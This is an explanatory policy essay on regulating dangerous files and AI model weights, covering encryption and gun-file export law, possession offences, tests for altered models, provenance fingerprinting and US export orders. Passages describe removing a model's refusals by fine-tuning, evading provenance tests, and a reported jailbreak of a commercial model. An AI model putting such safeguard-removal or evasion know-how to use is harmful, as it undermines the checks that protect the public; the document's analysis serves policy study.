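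Illinois, Texas and Florida also use licence fees to pay for removing orphan sources. Texas officials warned that their fund might not cover a large source, or several at once. The NRC's grant for recovering orphan sources nationwide had a lifetime limit of $150,000, which is less than the broker's price for disposing of one category 2 quantity of caesium.

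## What happened when the law tried to control dangerous files?

A regulator can give a radioactive source a serial number and follow it from seller to buyer, but anyone who receives a file can pass on perfect copies and still have the original. The US government tried to keep encryption software and gun designs from reaching foreigners by restricting transfers, but copies of both spread abroad anyway. Laws on child abuse images also punish possession, which is easier to enforce because police can recognise known images and almost nobody has a lawful reason to keep them.

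### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies. By the early 1990s, home computers could run strong encryption, and US officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications. The State Department classed encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. The rule restricted only transfer, so Americans could still keep and use any encryption within the United States.

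In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A Senate bill that year included a non-binding call for manufacturers to let the government read encrypted messages. Zimmermann explained in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he wanted PGP to spread widely before the law could forbid it. PGP soon reached other countries and became the most common way to encrypt email. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting the program illegally, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have recovered any of the copies already distributed.

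The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about a textbook that printed the complete code for several strong encryption methods. Karn (2000) recounts in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that the department let anyone export the book but required a licence to export a floppy disk containing the same code. A foreigner who had the book could still type the code into a computer.

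In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, in a font that a scanner could read. Two years later, activists took a newer version to Norway as 12 printed volumes with 6,000 pages of code, and began scanning them. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a copy of this version had already appeared on a Dutch server, presumably after an illegal export. The scanning therefore did little to make the program available in Europe, but it gave Europeans a copy with a lawful origin.

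The controls had more effect on companies. A software firm could not realistically ask its foreign customers to scan a book, so many firms sold a weakened version abroad. Transfer rules usually work well on companies, but that did not help much when a volunteer could give the stronger product away.

### How the encryption rules reached the courts

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the program, a description of the program in English and a paper about the method. The department said he needed one for all three, and dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

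The case depended on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language that trained people can read. Software then converts it into object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, applied to source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the licence rule was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who faced no deadline, and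 applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The judges expressed no opinion on object code.

The court later withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so the ruling does not bind other courts. But another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on a course website. Officials had told him that a printed textbook chapter needed no licence, but that an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled software. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

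Junger won only in part. The court accepted that national security could outweigh the right to publish code if the government showed that the harm was real and that its rule would directly reduce it. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider this question and new export rules.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) gave most publishers of encryption code what they wanted. From January 2000, people could post open-source encryption code without review if they sent the government the web address or a copy of the code, and they did not have to screen who downloaded it. Embargoes on countries such as Iran remained, and many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. Karn dropped his lawsuit, writing that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

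The government announced the new policy four months after Bernstein's victory, so the litigation may have influenced it. But officials also wanted to promote electronic commerce, which depends on encryption, and the old rules were no longer keeping the code from foreigners.

### Files that print guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down, but by then people had reportedly downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on other sites. Defense Distributed complied and later sued.

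In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printed guns threatened world peace and national security. It then settled and agreed to let the company publish the files, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge blocked the change. The company also faced a legal threat from New Jersey, so from August to November it mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

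In January 2020 the government moved control of most ordinary guns, and of the files for making them, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* generally exempts unclassified software from Commerce's export rules once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. This would have exempted every gun file that anyone posted online.

Commerce therefore wrote an exception, 15 CFR 734.7(c). A file for producing a gun, or the frame or receiver that forms its core, remains subject to export controls if someone posts it online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) explained that people could still freely discuss ideas about such files. Another exception keeps some published encryption software under control,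 so publication does not automatically exempt software from US export law.

States sued again, and a judge stopped Commerce from taking control of the files. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in April 2021 because it found that courts had no authority to review the change, as Courthouse News reported. Commerce took control of the files that May.

Critics thought the exception was too narrow. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, pointed out in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* that free software can quickly convert a design file that is not ready for a printer. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) largely answers this by stating that people need a licence before posting any file that software can, with little or no extra work, turn into instructions for making a gun. But Everytown also noted that the exception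 covers only files posted on the internet, so it would not cover someone who advertised a file to the whole world and emailed it to anyone who asked.

A bigger limitation is that these rules cover only exports, so the Bureau of Industry and Security does not regulate the transfer of gun files between Americans inside the United States. An American who receives a file this way can post it anonymously on a foreign site. The posting may be illegal, but the file would be public before investigators could find out who posted it.

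### New Jersey's law on gun files

New Jersey went further in November 2018 by making it a crime to distribute files that people can use to print guns or gun parts to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. It also banned people without such a licence from printing guns.

Defense Distributed has published its files online again since 2020, but according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), it excludes people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The law has therefore changed the behaviour of a company that the state can identify and sue. It probably has less effect on people who share files anonymously, or on someone in New Jersey whose friend in Pennsylvania emails them a copy. The ban on printing may be easier to enforce because printing produces a gun that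 police can find, although they still have to show who made it.

The company and a gun rights group argued that the law violated the First Amendment. A federal district court in New Jersey dismissed their case in 2023, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2026. The appeals judges agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code. They reasoned that an act is not constitutionally protected just because it can teach something, and gave bank robbery as an example.

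Under this test, a court must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The court did not apply the test to the gun files because the complaint did not explain what they contained or did. The lower court had given the company a chance to add these details, but the company declined.

Defense Distributed (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. It also argues that the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, without further evidence that the code is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and as of early December the Court had not decided whether to hear *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

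### Does the First Amendment protect model weights?

None of these rulings dealt with model weights, and lawyers can use them to argue either side. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. People write algorithms that others can read and learn from, whereas training sets weights automatically. A reader can't get an idea from billions of numbers as a cryptographer can from a page of source code. The main purpose of weights is to make a computer do something, which makes them look more like object code.

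In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is speech, although Mark and Scher say it rejected the idea. Another appeals court came closer to accepting it in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about software for unlocking DVDs. According to the Third Circuit's opinion, the judges in *Corley* presumed that both source code and object code are protected when one programmer uses them to communicate with another.

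A developer could apply this reasoning to model weights. The Ninth Circuit valued source code partly because it helped with peer review, and researchers publish weights so that others can examine a model, test its safety and check their results. Developers also make choices in training about how a model should answer questions, including political ones. A model's output is often text, so a restriction on its weights may affect speech more directly than a restriction on a file used to make a pistol.

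The case for protecting weights as speech seems strongest when a university researcher publishes a small model with a paper about how it works, and much weaker when a company delivers a frontier model to a customer's servers under a commercial contract. Because the Third Circuit's test depends on how people use code, a court could protect the same weights in one setting and not in the other. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection, but that much will depend on how expressive judges find their code.

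Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate them in some circumstances. In *Corley*, the court upheld a ban on the DVD software because the law targeted what the software did. A licensing system for publishing weights would face a harder test because it would be a prior restraint. But Congress could avoid the faults the court found in the encryption rules in *Bernstein* by setting clear grounds for refusing a licence, a firm deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court. Mark and Scher also expect the courts to accept a licensing system for model releases if it has proper safeguards. They think a law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

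Possession rules can raise free speech problems too. In 1969 the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for keeping obscene films at home. It made an exception in 1990, when it let Ohio ban the possession of child abuse images.

### Why possessing child abuse images is a crime

In the Ohio case, the Court considered more than the harm done in making an image. People who collect these images create demand for more abuse. Each image is a lasting record that continues to harm the child in it, and abusers use the images to persuade other children to take part. The Court also accepted that laws against producing and distributing the images had driven the trade underground, so states could no longer rely on those laws alone.

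A possession offence helps here because the police don't have to trace an image to its source. If they find it on someone's laptop, they can prosecute that person even if they never learn who sent it. The offence also gives people a reason to delete their copies, because deleting an image ends their possession of it.

Police still have to find the images among the thousands of innocent files on a typical phone. They can do this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so software can check the files on a device against a list of hashes from known abuse images, and nobody has to look at the pictures. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so investigators and technology companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

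Britain keeps a database of millions of known child sexual abuse files from police investigations. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) says border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. The scan alerts the officer to a match without showing the image or downloading the phone's contents. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% produced useful intelligence. These figures do not show how often a scan would find something on an ordinary traveller's phone, because officers may have chosen people they already suspected.

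About a fifth of the people whom officers asked in the trials refused. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets border officers require someone to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse images, and refusing without reasonable cause is an offence. But the scan only finds images already in the database, so it would miss a new photograph or a new image from an AI model.

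### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Some offenders now make child sexual abuse images by taking an ordinary AI image model and training it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The increase it reported implies that it identified 13 the year before. The foundation also found an anonymous web page with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

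It was already illegal in Britain to make or possess child sexual abuse images, but not the models adapted to create them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or for helping to create them, and to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so the offence can cover a file of weights as well as a website that runs the model for customers.

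The offence bans both possession and transfer, but only of models that someone made or adapted for this purpose. It does not cover an ordinary image model, even if an offender could misuse it. According to the factsheet, the offence is not aimed at AI developers whose models offenders misuse. It therefore does not affect the many lawful users of ordinary models, and no authority has to license them.

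Prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder planned to generate an image. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what they had. Someone who was sent it without asking has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Part of the burden of proof falls on the holder, as in Britain's 1883 law on explosives.

Other defences protect people who need to handle these models to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. They also cover the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. The government can also authorise organisations to possess the models for testing. Without these exceptions, an expert who examined a suspect's model for the police could commit the same crime as the suspect.

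Internet companies have separate protection. They are not liable for merely carrying a user's data or, under certain conditions, for storing it temporarily to speed up delivery. A company that hosts users' files is protected if it did not know that a file was an image generator and promptly removes it or disables access to it after finding out. So the company does not have to inspect every file in advance, but it cannot ignore a credible report.

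The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months also has to register with the police as a sex offender. If a company commits the offence, its directors and managers can be guilty too if they agreed to it or knowingly let it happen.

It is unclear whether the offence is in force yet. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that only some of its provisions took effect on June 29. The government brings most of the others into force by regulation. On August 25, the official online copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed section 72 as not yet in force. Another DWF briefing lists "image generators" among the measures already in force, though it may mean a related provision. The official copy is probably more reliable, but new regulations can take time to appear in it.

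The same Act treats "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people, less strictly. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists offences of making, adapting, supplying or offering these tools, but no offence of possessing them.

Once the image-generator offence applies, police will have to show what a model was made or adapted to do. This may be easy if the model's name, its training images or the page where it was offered reveals the purpose. If they have only the weights, they may have to run the model to find out. They could use hashes to find exact copies of a model they have already identified, but even a little further training would change the hash.

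## When is an altered model still the same regulated item?

A law on model weights, whether it restricts possession, transfer or use, has to say which files it covers. A list of file hashes would miss altered copies, but covering every altered copy would include many harmless models. Lawmakers can define the regulated item by how much computing went into it, what it can do, or which model it came from.

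### What each kind of alteration does

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. It can remove a model's refusals while leaving in place underlying knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent. It can also add abilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that someone can add dangerous abilities by accident, when an improvement made for a legitimate purpose also helps people do harm.

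Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and about 200 at half a byte. Almost every number in the file changes, yet the model usually behaves much as before, so a dangerous ability will probably survive unless the compression is severe.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by taking a weighted average. The models are usually fine-tuned versions of the same original model. If one is good at cyberattacks and the other at French, the merged model may do both well or both badly, and someone has to test it to find out which.

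Distillation produces a new set of weights by training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The new file can be a different size from the stronger model's and need not share any numbers with it. The new model mainly picks up the abilities that the outputs demonstrate, so it may learn virology from answers about virology but is unlikely to learn it from answers about cooking.

### Drawing the line by training compute

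Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but well below the 10^26 threshold in a US export rule from 2025.

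Developers plan their compute before training, so they can tell a regulator about a large model before it exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) nevertheless call compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Compute is also hard for outsiders to check, because an inspector who finds an unfamiliar file can count its weights but can't tell from the file how many tokens the model was trained on.

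A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer resources. Epoch AI measures the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower fall of five to ten times a year. At these rates, running a model that matches Llama 3.1 405B would have become between 30 and 260 times cheaper by September 2026.

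These figures cover the cost of running a model, not training it. They fell partly because of cheaper chips and competition, but also because of smaller models, which generally take less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A model below a compute threshold can therefore do what only models above it could do a year or two earlier.

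The EU also uses compute to decide when someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The law firm Freshfields says that those who can't estimate the original model's compute should use a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others.

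A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20, roughly one fifty-thousandth of that threshold, so someone could remove its safeguards without approaching the limit. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it measures how much compute an alteration uses rather than how the alteration changes the model.

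Williams and colleagues would deal with this mainly by making original developers reduce the risks from later alterations, because the people who alter models are numerous and scattered around the world. That could work for closed models but would do less for open-weight ones, whose developers lose control of the copies.

### Drawing the line by capability

A capability test measures what the law is meant to control. The AI Act partly relies on one, since the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in that class. But the Act's standard is relative to the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission expects it to rise. Llama 3.1 405B could drop out of the class because newer models are more capable, even though it could still help a criminal as much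 as it could in 2024.

A fixed standard would avoid this problem. For instance, a law could cover any model that helps untrained people complete a particular dangerous laboratory task. This is hard to measure reliably. A model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, so testers would have to remove its safety training first. Even then, the model may score poorly only because the testers did not find the right way to draw the ability out. People can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by connecting it to search engines, laboratory software or other tools.

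Testing every altered copy would also be expensive. A chemist can measure the concentration of a restricted chemical in a sample, but nobody has an equally quick and dependable test for dangerous abilities in a model.

### Drawing the line by descent

Under a descent test, an authority would examine one model, list it, and regulate every model made from it. This would cover a compressed copy or a copy with its refusals removed, without testing either. It would also cover a version adapted to do nothing but translate. The law could exempt altered models that pass a capability test, but their makers would have to pay for the test. The descent test would also miss an equally dangerous model that another company had trained from scratch.

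A model's holder may not know where it came from. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that Hugging Face lets users decide whether to name a model's parent and does not verify what they enter. More than 60% of the models name no parent. A person could download a merged model without realising that it contains a listed one, which would be a serious problem if possession were a crime.

### Recognising a model's origin from its weights

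Researchers have made progress on identifying which models a model was built from without relying on what its maker says. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model*, compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. A model processes text in successive layers, each with its own weights. For each layer, they calculated the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This gave every model a profile from its first layer to its last, and they measured how closely the profiles of each pair matched. The scores perfectly separated models built on the same base from models that only belonged to the same series, and they distinguished models in the same series from unrelated ones better than earlier methods did.

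Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that identifies a model's parent by reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model. They tested 15 public models against eight possible parents. The tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. It also matched a compressed model to its original, and estimated the proportions in one merged model to within about a percentage point. These are excellent results, but 15 models is a small sample.

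A dispute in July 2025 shows why a regulator would need more than a similarity score. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer profiles of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, and Huawei denied copying. People argued about the figure for days before anyone showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Recognising a model's origin from its answers

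If a model runs on someone else's server, investigators may only be able to send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same random prompts and checked whether a model's next word matched its suspected parent's more often than it matched those of unrelated models. In tests on over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the method found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its matches were correct.

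Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, used multiple-choice questions instead. They chose 40 questions that the suspected parent consistently got wrong in ways that an unrelated model rarely did. Teachers use the same reasoning to catch cheats, since two pupils are more likely to have copied if they share an odd mistake than if they share the right answer.

They tested 770 pairs of models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights. Their method identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. At the same error rate, the method from Nikolić and colleagues identified only 19.4%, apparently because many of the models received their prompts in different formats. When the formats matched, the best of the older methods identified 81.6%.

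In a large search, even a 1% error rate would produce many false matches, as with reports of suspicious chemical buyers. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on their method alone and recommend combining it with development records and other technical evidence.

These methods are also much less proven against people who want to hide a model's origin. Heavy retraining can weaken the resemblance to the parent, and someone who knows what kind of questions a test uses can train a model to answer them differently. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. Their tool cannot detect distillation, because the new model's weights do not come from the old one's. Even when a test proves descent, it does not show that the dangerous ability survived.

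### How US law treats part-finished guns

American gun law faced a similar problem with kits that buyers finish at home. Police asked the government to trace about 1,600 home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied this definition to some kits and part-finished frames. Their sellers would have to add serial numbers and follow the same rules as other gun dealers.

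In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Gun Control Act can cover some gun kits, rejecting manufacturers' and hobbyists' argument that it could not cover any, however complete. The majority considered the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

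The judges compared the kit with a starter gun, which fires blanks at races and which the Act names as a weapon. It takes a person with no special knowledge less than an hour to convert a starter gun to fire bullets. Assembling the kit took no more time, skill or equipment, so it counted as a weapon too.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide how incomplete a kit must be to fall outside the law, a question it compared to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the majority only had to find that it was valid for some kits. Under ATF's rule, other cases depend on how easy the kit is to complete, the time, expertise and equipment required, and whether the buyer can get any missing parts.

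### What "readily converted" would mean for a model

A similar test for models would be based on how much work it would take to make a file dangerous. A model that contains the information needed to make a nerve agent but is trained to refuse to explain it is like a pistol frame with a few plastic tabs left to cut off. Removing refusals can be very cheap, as the Llama 2 experiment showed, so they should not exempt a model from regulation. A model that lacks the information is more like a kit with a missing part. Whether it counted as a regulated item would depend on how easily someone could get the data to train it.

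A "readily converted" test would avoid the main weakness of the EU's one-third rule, which treats an alteration that takes little compute as too small to matter. Under the test, the original model would be regulated because altering it takes so little compute.

But the Court relied on a gun kit's obvious purpose, and noted that the Act does not cover industrial tools that happen to fire projectiles. A general-purpose model is more like an industrial tool, so a legislature would have to list the dangerous abilities instead of relying on the model's purpose. It would also need a benchmark for how much work a conversion may take, as the starter gun provides for firearms. For example, the law could give testers $10,000 of computing and a week to fine-tune a model before they measure what it can do. If the budget were too generous, the law could cover almost every capable open-weight model, including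 those that most people use to write code or translate documents.

Whether a model is "readily convertible" could also change with time. A gun kit that takes a day to finish now will probably take about a day in five years, but fine-tuning is likely to get cheaper as methods and chips improve. A model that people downloaded lawfully could therefore become "readily convertible" without being altered. To be fair to holders, the law could apply only after an authority had tested the model, published its name and given them time to comply.

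## Can the transfer of model weights be licensed?

Once a law defines which weights it covers, it can require a licence to transfer them. The United States has tried this twice. A rule from January 2025 covered the weights of the largest closed models, but the Commerce Department stopped enforcing it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, even though users never received the weights. Neither measure required a licence to publish weights, although publishing transfers them to anyone who downloads them.

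### What the 2025 rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's list of controlled exports. The entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold was roughly double what the most advanced models of the day had used, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The bureau left out smaller models because copies were already on computers around the world.

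Companies needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and the bureau would presume refusal. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy and that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model's full capabilities. But it made large exceptions, as shown by the example of an American developer with a closed model above the threshold.

| What the developer wanted to do | What the rule required |
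|---|---|
| Store the weights in Brazil, in a Japanese company's data centre | No licence, if the site met set security standards |
| Send the weights to a Brazilian company | A licence, which the bureau would normally refuse |
| Let a foreign engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights | No licence |
| Let the Brazilian company use the model over the internet | No licence |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | No licence |

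The Japanese company would qualify because Japan was one of 18 allies and partners whose companies the bureau trusted. Those companies could keep the weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. The rule also covered closed models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

The last row looks odd because a developer could release the weights publicly but not send them to one company in São Paulo. The bureau explained that it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and that the best closed models were more powerful than the open ones. It also judged that, for now, the benefits of open models to groups such as small translation companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks.

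Open models also limited the rule's coverage of closed ones. Perkins Coie notes that the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. This makes sense, because there is little point in restricting a model's weights when anyone can download a model that is as good. But it meant that a foreign developer could narrow the American control by publishing a better open model.

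### Did the government repeal the rule or only ignore it?

The rule required companies to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce it, so licensing under 4E091 was never really tested. Many writers have since described the rule as rescinded. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the date of rescission as May 2025, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives it as the start of President Trump's second term.

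Both are too early. GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) found that the rule was still in effect and in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule. The confusion is understandable, because one version of the department's announcement said that it had "announced" a rescission and another that it had "initiated" one. GAO also concluded that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule.

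Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The rule had therefore stayed on the books, unenforced, for 18 months. The repeal presumably also removed 4E091, which the rule had created.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells a single company that it now needs a licence, and it takes effect without public notice or comment. Commerce used it instead of 4E091, which was still law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or provide them to any foreign person, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic.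 Only US citizens and permanent residents could use the models freely.

Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities at short notice. Requests from a German student in Chicago and an American classmate look the same, and an internet address shows at most where someone is. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening, so a rule about transfers to foreigners also stopped Americans from using the models.

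The order also made Anthropic cut off allied governments, some of which were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week earlier, a presidential memorandum had sought to prevent this kind of cutoff at home by telling US security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their forces depended on.

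On June 26, Commerce eased the order to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. By July 1, Commerce had also reversed its decision on Fable 5. The law firm Steptoe reports that the department's AI laboratory tested the model's new safety filter.

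### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The letter gave no details of the danger, so the fullest account of the government's case comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In this account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and acted only when the company refused.

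Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do similar work without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release and had found no jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities.

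The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Steptoe describes a slightly more serious jailbreak than Anthropic does, since in one case the model showed how to exploit a flaw. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same, withdrawing Fable 5 would have protected hardly anyone. Still, a few harmless examples do not prove that the jailbreak would fail on harder targets. Outside testers could have compared the models before the government acted.

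Anthropic's more general objection is stronger. The company doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a government that withdraws a model over one narrow jailbreak could withdraw almost any model. A workable rule would have to specify how much extra danger justifies withdrawal.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, American export law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, which occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code. The legal dispute was about whether Anthropic releases either when it answers a foreign user's question.

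Of the three things that Rozenshtein says the government might control, the weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so this control would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and not its customers, but it could still do a lot of damage. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a control would shut out most of the engineers. That conclusion is probably too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. The 2025 rule had avoided this damage by exempting permanent staff.

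The government could instead control the model's answers. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. In the Law Reform Institute's test, models gave out restricted information about military equipment, which suggests that such disclosures are a real problem. But that would justify blocking only those answers. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, Lutnick's letter covered whole models, and he did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

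Access is the hardest of the three to treat as an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security said that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bureau therefore probably lacks that power under current law.

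Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation may let a foreign laboratory extract some of what the weights contain without receiving them. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. Someone with the object code has the entire program, whereas distillation yields only an imitation of the model. If giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, it is difficult to see why letting them put questions to a model should be.

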